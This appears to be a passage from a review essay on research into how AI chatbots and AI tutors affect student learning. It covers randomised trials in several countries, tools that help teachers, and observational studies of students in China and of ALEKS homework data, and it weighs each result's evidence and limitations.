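Lehmann and colleagues report that students who had GPT-3.5 solve exercises covered more topics but understood each one less, while students who asked for explanations understood more without covering more. This, too, comes from an exploratory analysis of students' own choices. Their trials provided a better test by accident, because the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting in the first one. In the second trial, three weeks later, the researchers enabled copy and paste, and the share of messages asking for solutions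 rose from 42% to 64%. The AI group still solved about four more exercises than the control group during the lesson, and its lead in improvement on the test was about the same as in the first trial. If outsourcing seriously harmed learning, that lead should have shrunk. The trials are too small to settle the matter, but they suggest that in a fixed 45 minutes the extra coverage can make up for shallower understanding.

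In spring 2023, Lehmann and colleagues followed 113 graduate students through two programming courses at a Dutch university. They compared each homework answer with 50 answers from GPT-3.5 to estimate how likely it was that the student had used ChatGPT. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from students' choices about using it, they relied on outages, which changed who could use it and when for reasons unrelated to the students. They estimated that handing in an answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered the student's marks on later questions by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

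The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Taken literally, it implies that ten copied answers would lower a student's mark by 0.6, in courses where the average homework mark was 0.95. The later questions were also homework, so they did not measure unaided performance.

The Turkish trial is the best test of the outsourcing theory because it randomly assigned classes to a chatbot that gave answers or to one, GPT Tutor, that did not. The GPT Tutor classes scored about 0.18 SD higher on the exam. GPT Tutor was also the only chatbot that had the solutions, so the two differed in accuracy, but the analysis of errors suggests that this mattered less. This is fairly good evidence that getting answers from a chatbot during practice harms learning. The evidence that asking a chatbot for explanations beats studying without AI is weaker, because the GPT Tutor students learned no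 more than the control group. Contractor and Reyes also cite a construction engineering trial by Hou and colleagues (2026), in which students given guidance on studying with AI outperformed those with unguided access.

What people stood to gain may matter as much as how they used the chatbot. The trials that found harm mostly rewarded finishing the practice, and the trials that found benefit or no effect mostly rewarded learning:

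| Trial | Participants analysed | Model | What participants were rewarded for | Effect on the first unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | about 840 students across the three arms | GPT-4 | Practice marks and exam marks | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fraction experiment | 585 adults | GPT-5 | Taking part | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | GPT-5 | Taking part | −0.42 SD |
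| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | GPT-4o | Taking part, with instructions to work fast | −0.74 SD |
| Lehmann and colleagues, no copy and paste | 107 students | GPT-3.5 | Taking part, plus each correct test answer | +0.09 SD, not significant |
| Lehmann and colleagues, copy and paste | 69 students | GPT-3.5 | Taking part, plus each correct test answer | +0.22 SD, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | GPT-4o | Taking part, plus test answers and essay quality | +0.27 SD |

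Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial earned a flat fee, so those who wanted to finish quickly had no reason to learn Trio. In Lehmann and colleagues' trials, students could not leave early and were paid a fixed 10 euros plus an amount that depended on their test performance, so copying answers gained them nothing. Homework is usually more like Shen and Tamkin's trial, because students earn marks for a finished product.

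This pattern is only a guess from seven results that also differ in subject, model and age group. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, although researchers could easily do so by giving all participants the same chatbot and paying half of them for the practice and half for the test.

### What short trials cannot show

The longest trial described in detail above gave students AI for four sessions, and the shortest for about ten minutes. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the loss they measured would last even a few hours, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Students who outsource work to AI every week may fall further behind, as the theory of dynamic complementarity predicts, or they may do badly in a few exams, notice, and stop.

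Trials that fix the time people spend cannot show what happens when AI lets them spend less. Contractor and Reyes stress that they measured learning per unit of time, and that their result does not mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

Another limitation is that all the researchers except Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, which could write an essay or a short program but needed the student to ask for each piece. Shen and Tamkin noticed that some programmers spent several minutes composing a single question, and thought this effort probably helped them learn. They expect larger losses in learning from AI agents, which can finish a task with hardly any questions from the user. None of these trials tested what happens when a student hands over a whole assignment in one sentence, which is now possible.

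A longer trial would be hard to run because the control group would have to do without AI for months. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after an explicit warning. The researchers solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording people's screens, and no school could record students' screens for a year of homework. If many students in the control group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and any real effect, good or bad, looks smaller than it is.

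*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence. Controlled trials can measure whether people are forming new skills, but not at the scale of current AI use. Records of everyday AI use have that scale, but they mostly show people applying skills they already have. The trials have also tested things a person can learn in an hour, such as the basics of Trio or the main facts about carbon capture. Learning to write well or construct a proof takes years, and a student who outsources that work to AI may not find out what she has missed until long after a trial would have ended.

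## Experiments with AI tutors and with AI for teachers

An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to teach, often inside a larger program with videos and exercises. It usually runs on the same kind of model that other students use to write essays. GPT Base and GPT Tutor, the two chatbots in the Turkish mathematics trial, both ran on GPT-4, but only the classes with GPT Base did worse than the control group in the exam. The difference came from how the chatbots were set up, and researchers have since tried many other set-ups.

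### What turns a chatbot into a tutor

The simplest part of an AI tutor is the written instructions that the model receives before the student types anything. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a tutor for a Python course in Taipei that was instructed to avoid giving answers until the student had made a real effort. When a student asked for the answer to an exercise on writing code to identify odd numbers, the tutor asked what the student had tried so far.

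Simply instructing an AI tutor not to give away answers can fail, because developers train models to be helpful and students keep asking. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes withholding a known answer under pressure, while still helping the student, as the hardest thing for a capable model to do. Its solution is to have separate software, not the model, decide at each turn whether to withhold the answer, and a fixed check enforces the decision.

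Teachers can also supply the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, as they did for GPT Tutor. A newer model needs the solutions less, but it still lacks information about which mistakes a particular class tends to make.

Other features belong to the program around the chatbot, such as a mastery rule, which requires students to get several problems in a row right before they can move on. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) argue that this rule removes the point of copying, because a student who copies one answer is still stuck at the next problem. The program can also choose the next problem, either in a fixed order from easy to hard or based on how the student is doing.

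Most trials change several of these things at once, and often add teacher training or extra lessons, so they can show that a package works but rarely which part of it is responsible.

### Gains over ordinary teaching

Early trials of AI in education were mostly small and short. Chung and colleagues point to a meta-analysis of 51 experiments, published up to early 2025, in which the typical group had about 36 students and most trials lasted eight weeks or less. Some newer trials are far larger. Ma, Feng and colleagues ran a trial with 8,647 primary pupils in rural China to test software that uses AI to personalise practice (*Putting AI to the Test*).

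The most striking gain comes from a small trial at Harvard. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a GPT-4 tutor built for a physics course with a class in which students solved problems instead of listening to a lecture. Each student had one lesson of each kind, in consecutive weeks and in random order. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that the 194 students scored a median of 4.5 out of 5 after the AI lesson and about a point less after the class, an effect of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations.

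That is several times the average effect of human tutoring, which *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts at roughly 0.3 SD. The test probably explains much of the difference, because it covered a single lesson and came straight after it. Anything that helped students follow that lesson would raise their scores. The comparison was demanding, though, because the class was well taught. A test a month later would show how much the students remembered.

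Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, ran a longer trial in junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. It trained mathematics teachers to use Guided Learning, a teaching mode in Gemini, and asked them to build it into half of their lesson time for nine weeks in late 2025. The teachers designed the lessons themselves. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google hired an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Contractor and Reyes report that the final analysis included 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, and that the gain was 0.26 SD.

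The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) points out that the AI lessons widened the gap between the strongest pupils in Sierra Leone and the rest, because the strongest gained most. It also predicts a smaller gain where pupils start from a higher level and the control group is improving quickly too.

De Simone and colleagues (2025), a World Bank team, found a similar result in Nigeria. Secondary students attended after-school English classes for six weeks in 2024 and worked with Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 SD, and students who already had good marks gained more. The control group had no extra classes, so some of the gain may come from the extra hours of English.

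A chat window may suit stronger pupils because using it requires reading replies and thinking of questions. Oreopoulos and Low report that leaders at Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, found that students often struggled to ask the questions its AI tutor depends on.

### Choosing the next problem

The Taipei course took the opposite approach and had an algorithm choose practice problems for a randomly chosen half of the students. The other half got their problems in a fixed order. Everyone in the five-month course had the same lessons and the same GPT-4o tutor.

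The algorithm estimates three things about each student: starting level, the highest level the student could reach with practice, and speed of learning. After each problem, a language model judges how many serious attempts the student made and how good the student's conversation with the tutor was, and the algorithm updates its estimates. It then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence that should teach the student most.

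Older systems of this kind record only whether an answer was right or wrong. Here, such a system would have wrongly shown that no one was learning, because beginners' code almost never runs the first time, often because of a typing error.

In the final exam, which students wrote by hand without devices, the group with personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher. Both groups had solved about the same number of problems, but the personalised group had spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains nearly the whole gain. They can't be sure, because students chose how much effort to make, and something else may have raised both effort and scores.

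Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. Both groups had the tutor, so the trial shows only that personalised practice works better than practice in a fixed order, not that the tutor itself helped. The result excludes about a quarter of the 1,047 enrolled students, including those who dropped out or whom the researchers suspected of cheating, though the two groups lost similar numbers.

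Headlines about such trials often convert the gain into months or years of schooling. Chung and colleagues equate their 0.15 SD with six to nine months, and Google's trial came with a figure of 1.2 to 1.7 years for 0.26 SD. These figures depend heavily on how much a student is assumed to learn in a normal year. Chung and colleagues cite two World Bank benchmarks, 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year across a pool of countries and 0.20 to 0.30 SD in high-performing school systems:

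| | Gain | Converted at 0.15–0.21 SD a year | Converted at 0.20–0.30 SD a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei | 0.15 SD | 0.7 to 1 year | 6 to 9 months |
| Sierra Leone | 0.258 SD | 1.2 to 1.7 years | 0.9 to 1.3 years |

Each published figure is based on a measure suited to its country, so the figures aren't comparable. Chung told The Hechinger Report that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

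### Little gain over good software

AI tutors have done less well when compared with software that already teaches competently. Oreopoulos and colleagues made this comparison in March 2026 with 6,997 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils spent one mathematics lesson on NUMI, a program of short videos and practice problems that the researchers' team had built. A week later, 6,327 of them took a short test without AI.

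Pupils were randomly assigned to use NUMI with or without an AI tutor. Those without the tutor saw a worked solution whenever they made a mistake. Those with it could ask for help getting started, and the tutor responded with a question offering two possible first steps, one of them a common misconception. After a first mistake, it took them through the solution step by step. Pupils were also randomly assigned to work with or without a mastery rule of three correct answers in a row.

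Each pupil practised one of two topics, and the test had two questions on each. The last column of this table shows how many more questions pupils got right on the topic they had practised than on the other one:

| Version of NUMI | Problems done in the first exercise | Got three right in a row | Extra questions right a week later, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no mastery rule | 5.2 | 30% | 0.11 |
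| AI, no mastery rule | 4.2 | 28% | 0.09 |
| No AI, mastery rule | 9.8 | 58% | 0.10 |
| AI and mastery rule | 6.9 | 57% | 0.12 |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, so the trial found no overall gain from AI. The mastery rule nearly doubled the share of pupils who got three problems right in a row, but pupils under the rule remembered no more a week later. Some may have understood the problems only briefly, and others may have guessed until they got three right.

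One result favours the AI tutor. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40% of those with AI answered the test question on the first exercise correctly, against 37% of those without. If AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100, so it just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Walker and colleagues nevertheless report a significant gain on practised material under the mastery rule. The significant estimate is of how much better AI worked with the rule than without it. About half of that difference arises because AI pupils without the rule did slightly worse than pupils with no AI.

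The tutor seemed to help pupils recover from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after an error, though they took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. They did fewer problems but learned at least as much, which is mildly encouraging. However, the whole lesson raised scores by only about a tenth of a question on a four-question test, so the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit from AI. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an education think tank, that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

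A two-year trial in the same district tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose grades in 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in the existing daily remedial sessions for pupils who are behind in mathematics. The other grades had their usual sessions, many of which used other practice software. Pupils in the Khanmigo grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a pupil who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 SD.

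Those gains are about what earlier research predicts for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without any AI. The pupils rarely used the tutor. Nearly all tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

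The result has been easy to understate or overstate. In the press coverage that EdWorkingPapers lists, one article reports that the trial found no learning gains, while Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, highlights the 0.14 SD gain. Pupils did gain, but probably from the exercises. Khan Academy has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo appears during practice without pupils having to open it, and Chalkbeat quoted Khan as saying that the AI had to be "woven into" the content.

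The size of the gain in these trials depends partly on what the AI was up against:

| Trial | Who made the AI tool | Who ran the trial | What the comparison group had | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | The researchers | The researchers | A well-taught class | 0.73 to 1.3 SD, immediately |
| Sierra Leone | Google | Google | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Nigeria | Microsoft | World Bank team | No extra lessons | 0.23 SD in English |
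| Taipei | The researchers, using GPT-4o | The researchers | The same tutor and a fixed order of problems | 0.15 SD |
| Khanmigo | Khan Academy | Outside economists | Usual remedial sessions, often with software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| NUMI | The researchers | The researchers | The same program without AI | None overall |

Google had an interest in a good result in Sierra Leone, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gain, since the World Bank found nearly as large an effect in Nigeria with another company's product. Researchers who test tools they built also have a stake in the result. Foundations and research councils funded the Tennessee trials, and Khan Academy supplied data and advice. The Taipei trial was a partnership with the city government and the American Institute in Taiwan, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports that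 a research institute at the Wharton business school paid for part of it.

### Should a tutor withhold the answer?

Khanmigo, NUMI and the Taipei tutor all hold back answers to some degree. Khan Academy designed Khanmigo this way because it worried that a chatbot would otherwise do students' work for them, and the Turkish trial later seemed to justify that caution. But the two chatbots in that trial also differed in other ways, and a newer experiment gives some evidence against holding back answers.

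In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), Cao and colleagues taught 199 American college students a principle about when to combine words and pictures in teaching materials. GPT-5 commented on the students' responses to exercises. One group, chosen at random, got the correct answer and an explanation every time. The other group first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer only if they kept struggling. The students who got answers immediately scored higher on the test afterwards, although the hint group found the feedback more encouraging, put in more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

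The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Turkish trial | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | High school students, in class | College students, recruited online |
| Material | Mathematical procedures | One principle and how to recognise it |
| Model | GPT-4, often wrong without the solutions | GPT-5 |
| Source of the hints | Teachers' solutions and lists of mistakes | The AI |
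| Did the hints end in the answer? | No | Yes, if the student kept struggling |
| When answers were available | At any time, in GPT Base | After the student had responded |

The last row seems the most important. Students with GPT Base could ask for the answer before thinking about the problem, and that was their most common request. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, every student had to respond first, so the answer worked as a correction. Psychologists who study learning would expect the answer to have opposite effects in these two cases. Walker and colleagues suggest another explanation, that hints written by a teacher are more useful than hints an AI makes up. Both explanations could be true.

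NUMI offers some support for the first explanation. Its pupils without AI saw the full solution right after each mistake, and a week later they did about as well as pupils the tutor had led through the steps. Seeing the answer after trying doesn't seem to have hurt them much, if at all.

Other experiments complicate the idea that trying first is what matters. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an exam, and gave some of them a GPT-4 tutor as well. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. According to 190researchblog, in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students who had to read the textbook for ten minutes before using the tutor did significantly worse than those with unrestricted access, who could use it from the start. (The 0.34 SD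 that Contractor and Reyes give for this trial is probably for unrestricted access alone.) Reading is not the same as attempting a problem, but Walker and colleagues also describe an American trial in which making students attempt the task before using AI brought no significant benefit.

In Spain, by contrast, Rotter and colleagues (2026) found that university students learned more from a reading task when software decided whether and when they could use AI than when they could use it freely. Much as in the Turkish study, the students with restricted access did no better than students without AI. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) gave 241 German pupils either plain GPT-4o or versions with added teaching prompts, which encouraged them to use study strategies or to think about why the material mattered. They found no significant difference in what the pupils learned.

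Students may also give up on a tutor that withholds answers, a problem that short experiments tend to miss. Most pupils in the Khanmigo trial ignored the tutor even though it was one click away. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that GPT Tutor may have failed to improve exam results because students lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. Students might learn more from a tutor that gives slightly too much help than from a stricter one they don't use.

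A proper experiment would give students the same tutor and vary only whether it gives answers. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* proposes such an experiment with three groups. One group would have no tutor, another would have a tutor that withholds answers, and the third would have an instructor who can switch on explanations. Students would take a test without AI two weeks after the unit.

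### AI in teachers' hands

AI can also help the person teaching. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested a tool that uses a tutor's written chat with a pupil to suggest three replies. The tutor can use one, edit it or ask for others. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that 1,000 American elementary pupils took part between March and May 2024.

Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. For pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was up to 9 points. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, according to Oreopoulos and colleagues, so weaker tutors may have been learning to behave like better ones. However, a rough calculation in the paper puts the effect on a normal school test at only 0.024 SD for a full year of tutoring, about a third of the yearly gain in the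 Khanmigo trial.

A trial in five British schools went further and let the AI write the messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes how Google and Eedi, a mathematics practice platform, tested Google's LearnLM model on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who needed help were randomly given a fixed hint, a live chat with a human tutor, or a live chat in which a tutor checked messages drafted by LearnLM. Pupils believed they were talking to a person. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with few or no changes. Pupils correctly answered 66% of problems on the next topic after LearnLM chats, 61% after chats with a human alone and 56% after hints. The trial was small and exploratory, and both companies had a product to promote. It also didn't test LearnLM without a tutor checking its messages.

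Lu and colleagues (2026) gave AI suggestions to teaching assistants at an American university, who then wrote nearly twice as much feedback on students' written work, and better feedback, in the same amount of time. Students who got this feedback revised their work better but did no better on a later test, which fits the familiar gap between assisted and unaided performance.

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, describes a trial that gave teachers at a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool that could help with most parts of their work. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the trial covered 14 schools, 193 teachers and 2,816 students, and the tool ran on GPT-4o. Teachers used it mainly to make lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. Students were not told about the tool, but their motivation still fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and they found their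 courses less enjoyable and less interesting than did students whose teachers worked as usual.

A fall of 0.11 SD is small, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had been below average before the trial, the opposite of the result with Tutor CoPilot.

Sungu told FutureEd that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch", much as students do. The records fit this, since teachers accepted most of the tool's output with minimal changes. A weak teacher may hand out an AI-written exercise that a strong one might notice is dull or too hard. Tutor CoPilot's users had a much easier task, because they only had to choose one of three short replies to a pupil they were already talking to, and could see at once whether it worked. The trials also differed in country, subject and the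 age of the pupils, so this explanation remains a guess.

If the Turkish study is right, time saved and the quality of lesson plans are not enough to judge these tools by. Roy and colleagues (2024) found that AI cut the time teachers in England spent preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their lesson plans. The Turkish teachers' materials might also have shown no loss in quality, because the harm appeared in students' motivation and, among students of weaker teachers, in exam scores.

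## Exam results when students take up AI on their own

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the AI tool and decided who could use it. At home, students pick their own tools and use them however they like. In the most detailed study of this kind of use, Strömberg and colleagues examined 30 months of marks from 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell sharply.

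The county has more than a million people and a GDP per person of just under 6,000 US dollars. The students attended nine schools and made up about 90% of the county's secondary students. Every month they sat closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects. They did weekly homework on a digital platform, which recorded when they opened and handed in each assignment.

In late June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students whether they used AI and when they had started. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the survey. Uptake sped up in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. Students mostly used general-purpose Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and used them most for mathematics and English.

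### Comparing students who start at different times

Difference-in-differences, which sets the change among adopters against the change among others, is harder to apply when people adopt at different times, as these students did. Suppose exam scores in a school went like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average exam score | September | December | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who start using AI in October | 100 | 92 | 84 |
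| Students who start using AI in January | 100 | 102 | 94 |
| Students who never start | 98 | 100 | 102 |

Between September and December, the October starters lose 8 points while the students who never use AI gain 2, so the estimated effect of two months of AI is minus 10 points. Between December and March, the January starters also lose 8 points while the never-users gain 2, so the estimated effect of their first two months is also minus 10. From September to March, the October starters lose 16 points and the never-users gain 4, so the estimated effect of five months of AI is minus 20.

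Strömberg and colleagues compared each group of starters with students who had still not used AI by June 2025, then averaged the results by how long students had been using AI. Both groups of AI users lose 8 points between December and March, so someone who compared them only with each other would wrongly conclude that starting to use AI in January did no harm.

Before the users took up AI, their exam marks moved in parallel with those of students who never did, which supports the method's main assumption, and the two groups' average marks differed by only about 0.2%.

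### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and their monthly exam marks 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The average time they spent on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. The gap in exam marks grew for about six months and then levelled off.

Students who used AI also did worse in China's two entrance exams, the Zhongkao for high school and the Gaokao for university. Experts write these exams for the whole province, and markers do not know whose paper they are marking. Students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower in the Zhongkao and 18% lower in the Gaokao. On average, AI users as a whole scored about 7% lower in each exam. Strömberg and colleagues explain that the entrance exams cover several years of lessons, so a student who started using AI in January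 2025 had already learned most of the material without it.

The loss in the monthly exams varied a lot:

| | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chinese, 9% | Social sciences, 27% |
| Weekly time using AI | Up to 1 hour, 5% | 5 hours or more, 30% |
| Marks in September 2022 | Bottom third, 16% | Top third, 24% |
| School level | Grades 10–12, 17% | Grades 7–9, 24% |
| Sex | Girls, 18% | Boys, 22% |

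Boys lost more mainly because they spent more time using AI. Heavier users lost more, as we would expect if AI caused the harm, but students chose their own hours, and those who used AI most may also have been losing interest in school. It is surprising that strong students lost more, since weaker students benefited least in some of the experiments with chatbots. Strong students may have lost more because homework was teaching them more.

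### Students who kept doing their homework

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed into their chatbots, so they used homework times to infer whether students were outsourcing the work. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in less than that, and half finished in under 45 minutes. These fast finishers got very high homework marks and very low exam marks.

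AI users who spent between 50 and 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and got better homework marks. The AI users' marks before they started using AI were close to average, so they weren't just unusually able students. This is evidence that students can use AI without learning less, but not that it helps them learn more.

Making the other 81% spend longer on homework might not help them. Students who kept their homework time may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. If they were better at learning with AI, the other students would need to learn that skill, and extra time alone would not teach it.

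Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week on homework, only 5 or 6% of their study time, yet their exam marks fell by 20%. Homework may teach far more per hour than class time, as research on retrieval practice would suggest. Students who outsource their weekly homework probably outsource other work too, and may get less out of lessons because they are less prepared. It is also possible that AI caused only part of the drop.

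### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

The 20% drop in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. It would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th.

The figure is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's marks across all subjects. A student who is bad at physics may be good at history, so averages differ less between students than marks in a single subject do. On a scale where 100 is the average score of students not using AI, the standard deviation was about 15 points for the average of all subjects but 26 points for mathematics. AI users lost 22 points in mathematics, or 0.84 SD. When each subject is measured separately, the typical loss is about 0.7 SD, half of 1.4 SD. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 24th.

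Both figures are correct. The larger one is more relevant to a student competing for a school place on total marks, while the smaller one is better for comparisons with experiments, which usually test one subject. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes compares the 1.4 SD loss with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria and concludes that the gain is less than a quarter as large. Compared with the within-subject loss, the gain is closer to half as large.

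Comparing losses as percentages can also mislead. Strömberg and colleagues note that the loss they found is similar to the 17% loss among students who practised with GPT Base in the Turkish trial. But marks in the Turkish exam were so low that the loss there was only 0.19 SD. The mathematics loss in the Chinese study was more than four times as large in standard deviations. Months of outsourcing could plausibly do more harm than four practice sessions, but a loss this large needs strong evidence.

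### Could something else explain the loss?

The most obvious weakness is that students reported from memory when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but the researchers could not tell whether the students did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if students had reported starting later than they did, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported date, and they didn't. Reporting too early a date would only have made the loss seem to build up more slowly.

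A student could also have blamed AI for a fall in exam marks and reported starting to use it when the fall began, which would make AI look harmful even if it wasn't. But on the digital platform, homework times fell and homework marks rose over the same months, which is hard to explain unless the students had started using AI.

Some of the earliest dates are hard to believe, because the study includes students who said they had started using generative AI in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Students in mainland China then needed a VPN to reach ChatGPT, and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. The students who gave these early dates may have misremembered or counted older homework apps as AI. The 20% loss in monthly exams probably depends mostly on students who started later. The 18% and 24% figures for the entrance exams are less reliable, because they come entirely from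 the small minority who said they had started by June 2023.

The students who never used AI might also be a poor comparison group. By 2025 they were only about a fifth of all students, and a teenager who avoids AI when most classmates use it may be unusual. However, they were very similar to AI users in family income, sex, earlier marks and almost everything else the researchers could measure. Strömberg and colleagues also repeated their analysis with a comparison group that included students who had not yet started using AI. They report the same results to two decimal places, although the larger group should have changed them at least slightly. The table may contain a mistake, so this check is not very reassuring.

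Teachers could have distorted the results by setting easier exams as their students' marks fell. To test this, Strömberg and colleagues looked at exams that were the same across the county and found a loss of 23%. They also found no sign that non-users did worse in classes with more AI users, which could have happened if the AI users had stopped studying and distracted them.

Demombynes suggests in his World Bank article that something else may have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. In parts of China, many parents move away for work and leave their children behind, and those children's marks drop. A child whose parents have just left might well start using a chatbot for homework. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students in their sample lost more than 20% over six months without using AI. Such losses were also very rare in 2022 and 2023, when most students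 had not started using AI and family troubles were presumably just as common. Demombynes accepts that such shocks cannot explain most of the loss, but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller than estimated.

AI users could lose a fifth of their marks without schools noticing. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam marks by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024, because few students were using it. The loss reached 9.9% by June 2025, when most users had started too recently to show the full effect. Each teacher usually sees a student's marks in only one subject, where losses of 20% happen in about 4% of cases even without AI. Students see all their marks, but may not realise that AI is the reason for the fall.

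These replies explain why nobody raised the alarm, but they don't show that the county's average fell. The researchers calculated the 3.4% and 9.9% by multiplying their estimated loss by the share of students using AI. A better test would compare the county's entrance exam results with those of counties in the same province where fewer students used AI.

### A shrinking loss

The loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar decline among students who said they had started in October 2022, so the change does not seem to come from a shift in which students take up AI. They suggest that students or teachers may be adapting. Some of the decline may not be real, because the 25% comes from students whose reported starting dates are least believable.

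The decline also counts against dynamic complementarity, which predicts that losses keep growing. The monthly exam loss stopped growing after about six months, and among the earliest users it shrank. The entrance exam losses kept growing for two years, but we would expect that even without dynamic complementarity, because those exams cover several years of work.

AI models became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, so better models did not automatically lead to larger losses. The data end before most students could have an AI agent do a whole evening's homework at once.

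### Problems that students can paste into a chatbot

Researchers can also study this without asking students about AI, by comparing types of homework. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used records from ALEKS, an American program for practising mathematics, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with problems that require reading and moving a graph on the screen. If students used chatbots, the time they spent should fall mainly for word problems, whereas if they became faster or lazier, it should fall for both types.

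The researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use AI. Time on graph problems stayed about the same. Before ChatGPT, the relative time high school and college students spent on word problems had been rising slightly each year, so the true fall may be larger.

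Records from a mathematics placement test used by more than 400 American colleges help rule out other explanations. By the end of the period, students who took the test unsupervised answered word problems about 12% faster relative to graph problems, while those who took it under supervision showed no change. If students had become better at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

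To find out whether students also knew less, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at questions that the test assigns at random to check what students have retained. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a problem that 60% of students used to get right would fall to about 53%. In unsupervised tests, where students could cheat, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same problem from 60% to about 74%.

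The fall in time on word problems is strong evidence that students use AI on them, but the evidence that they learned less is weaker. It comes from only 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, and the true fall in the odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The time records and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody knows whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later did badly. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they never observed AI use directly.

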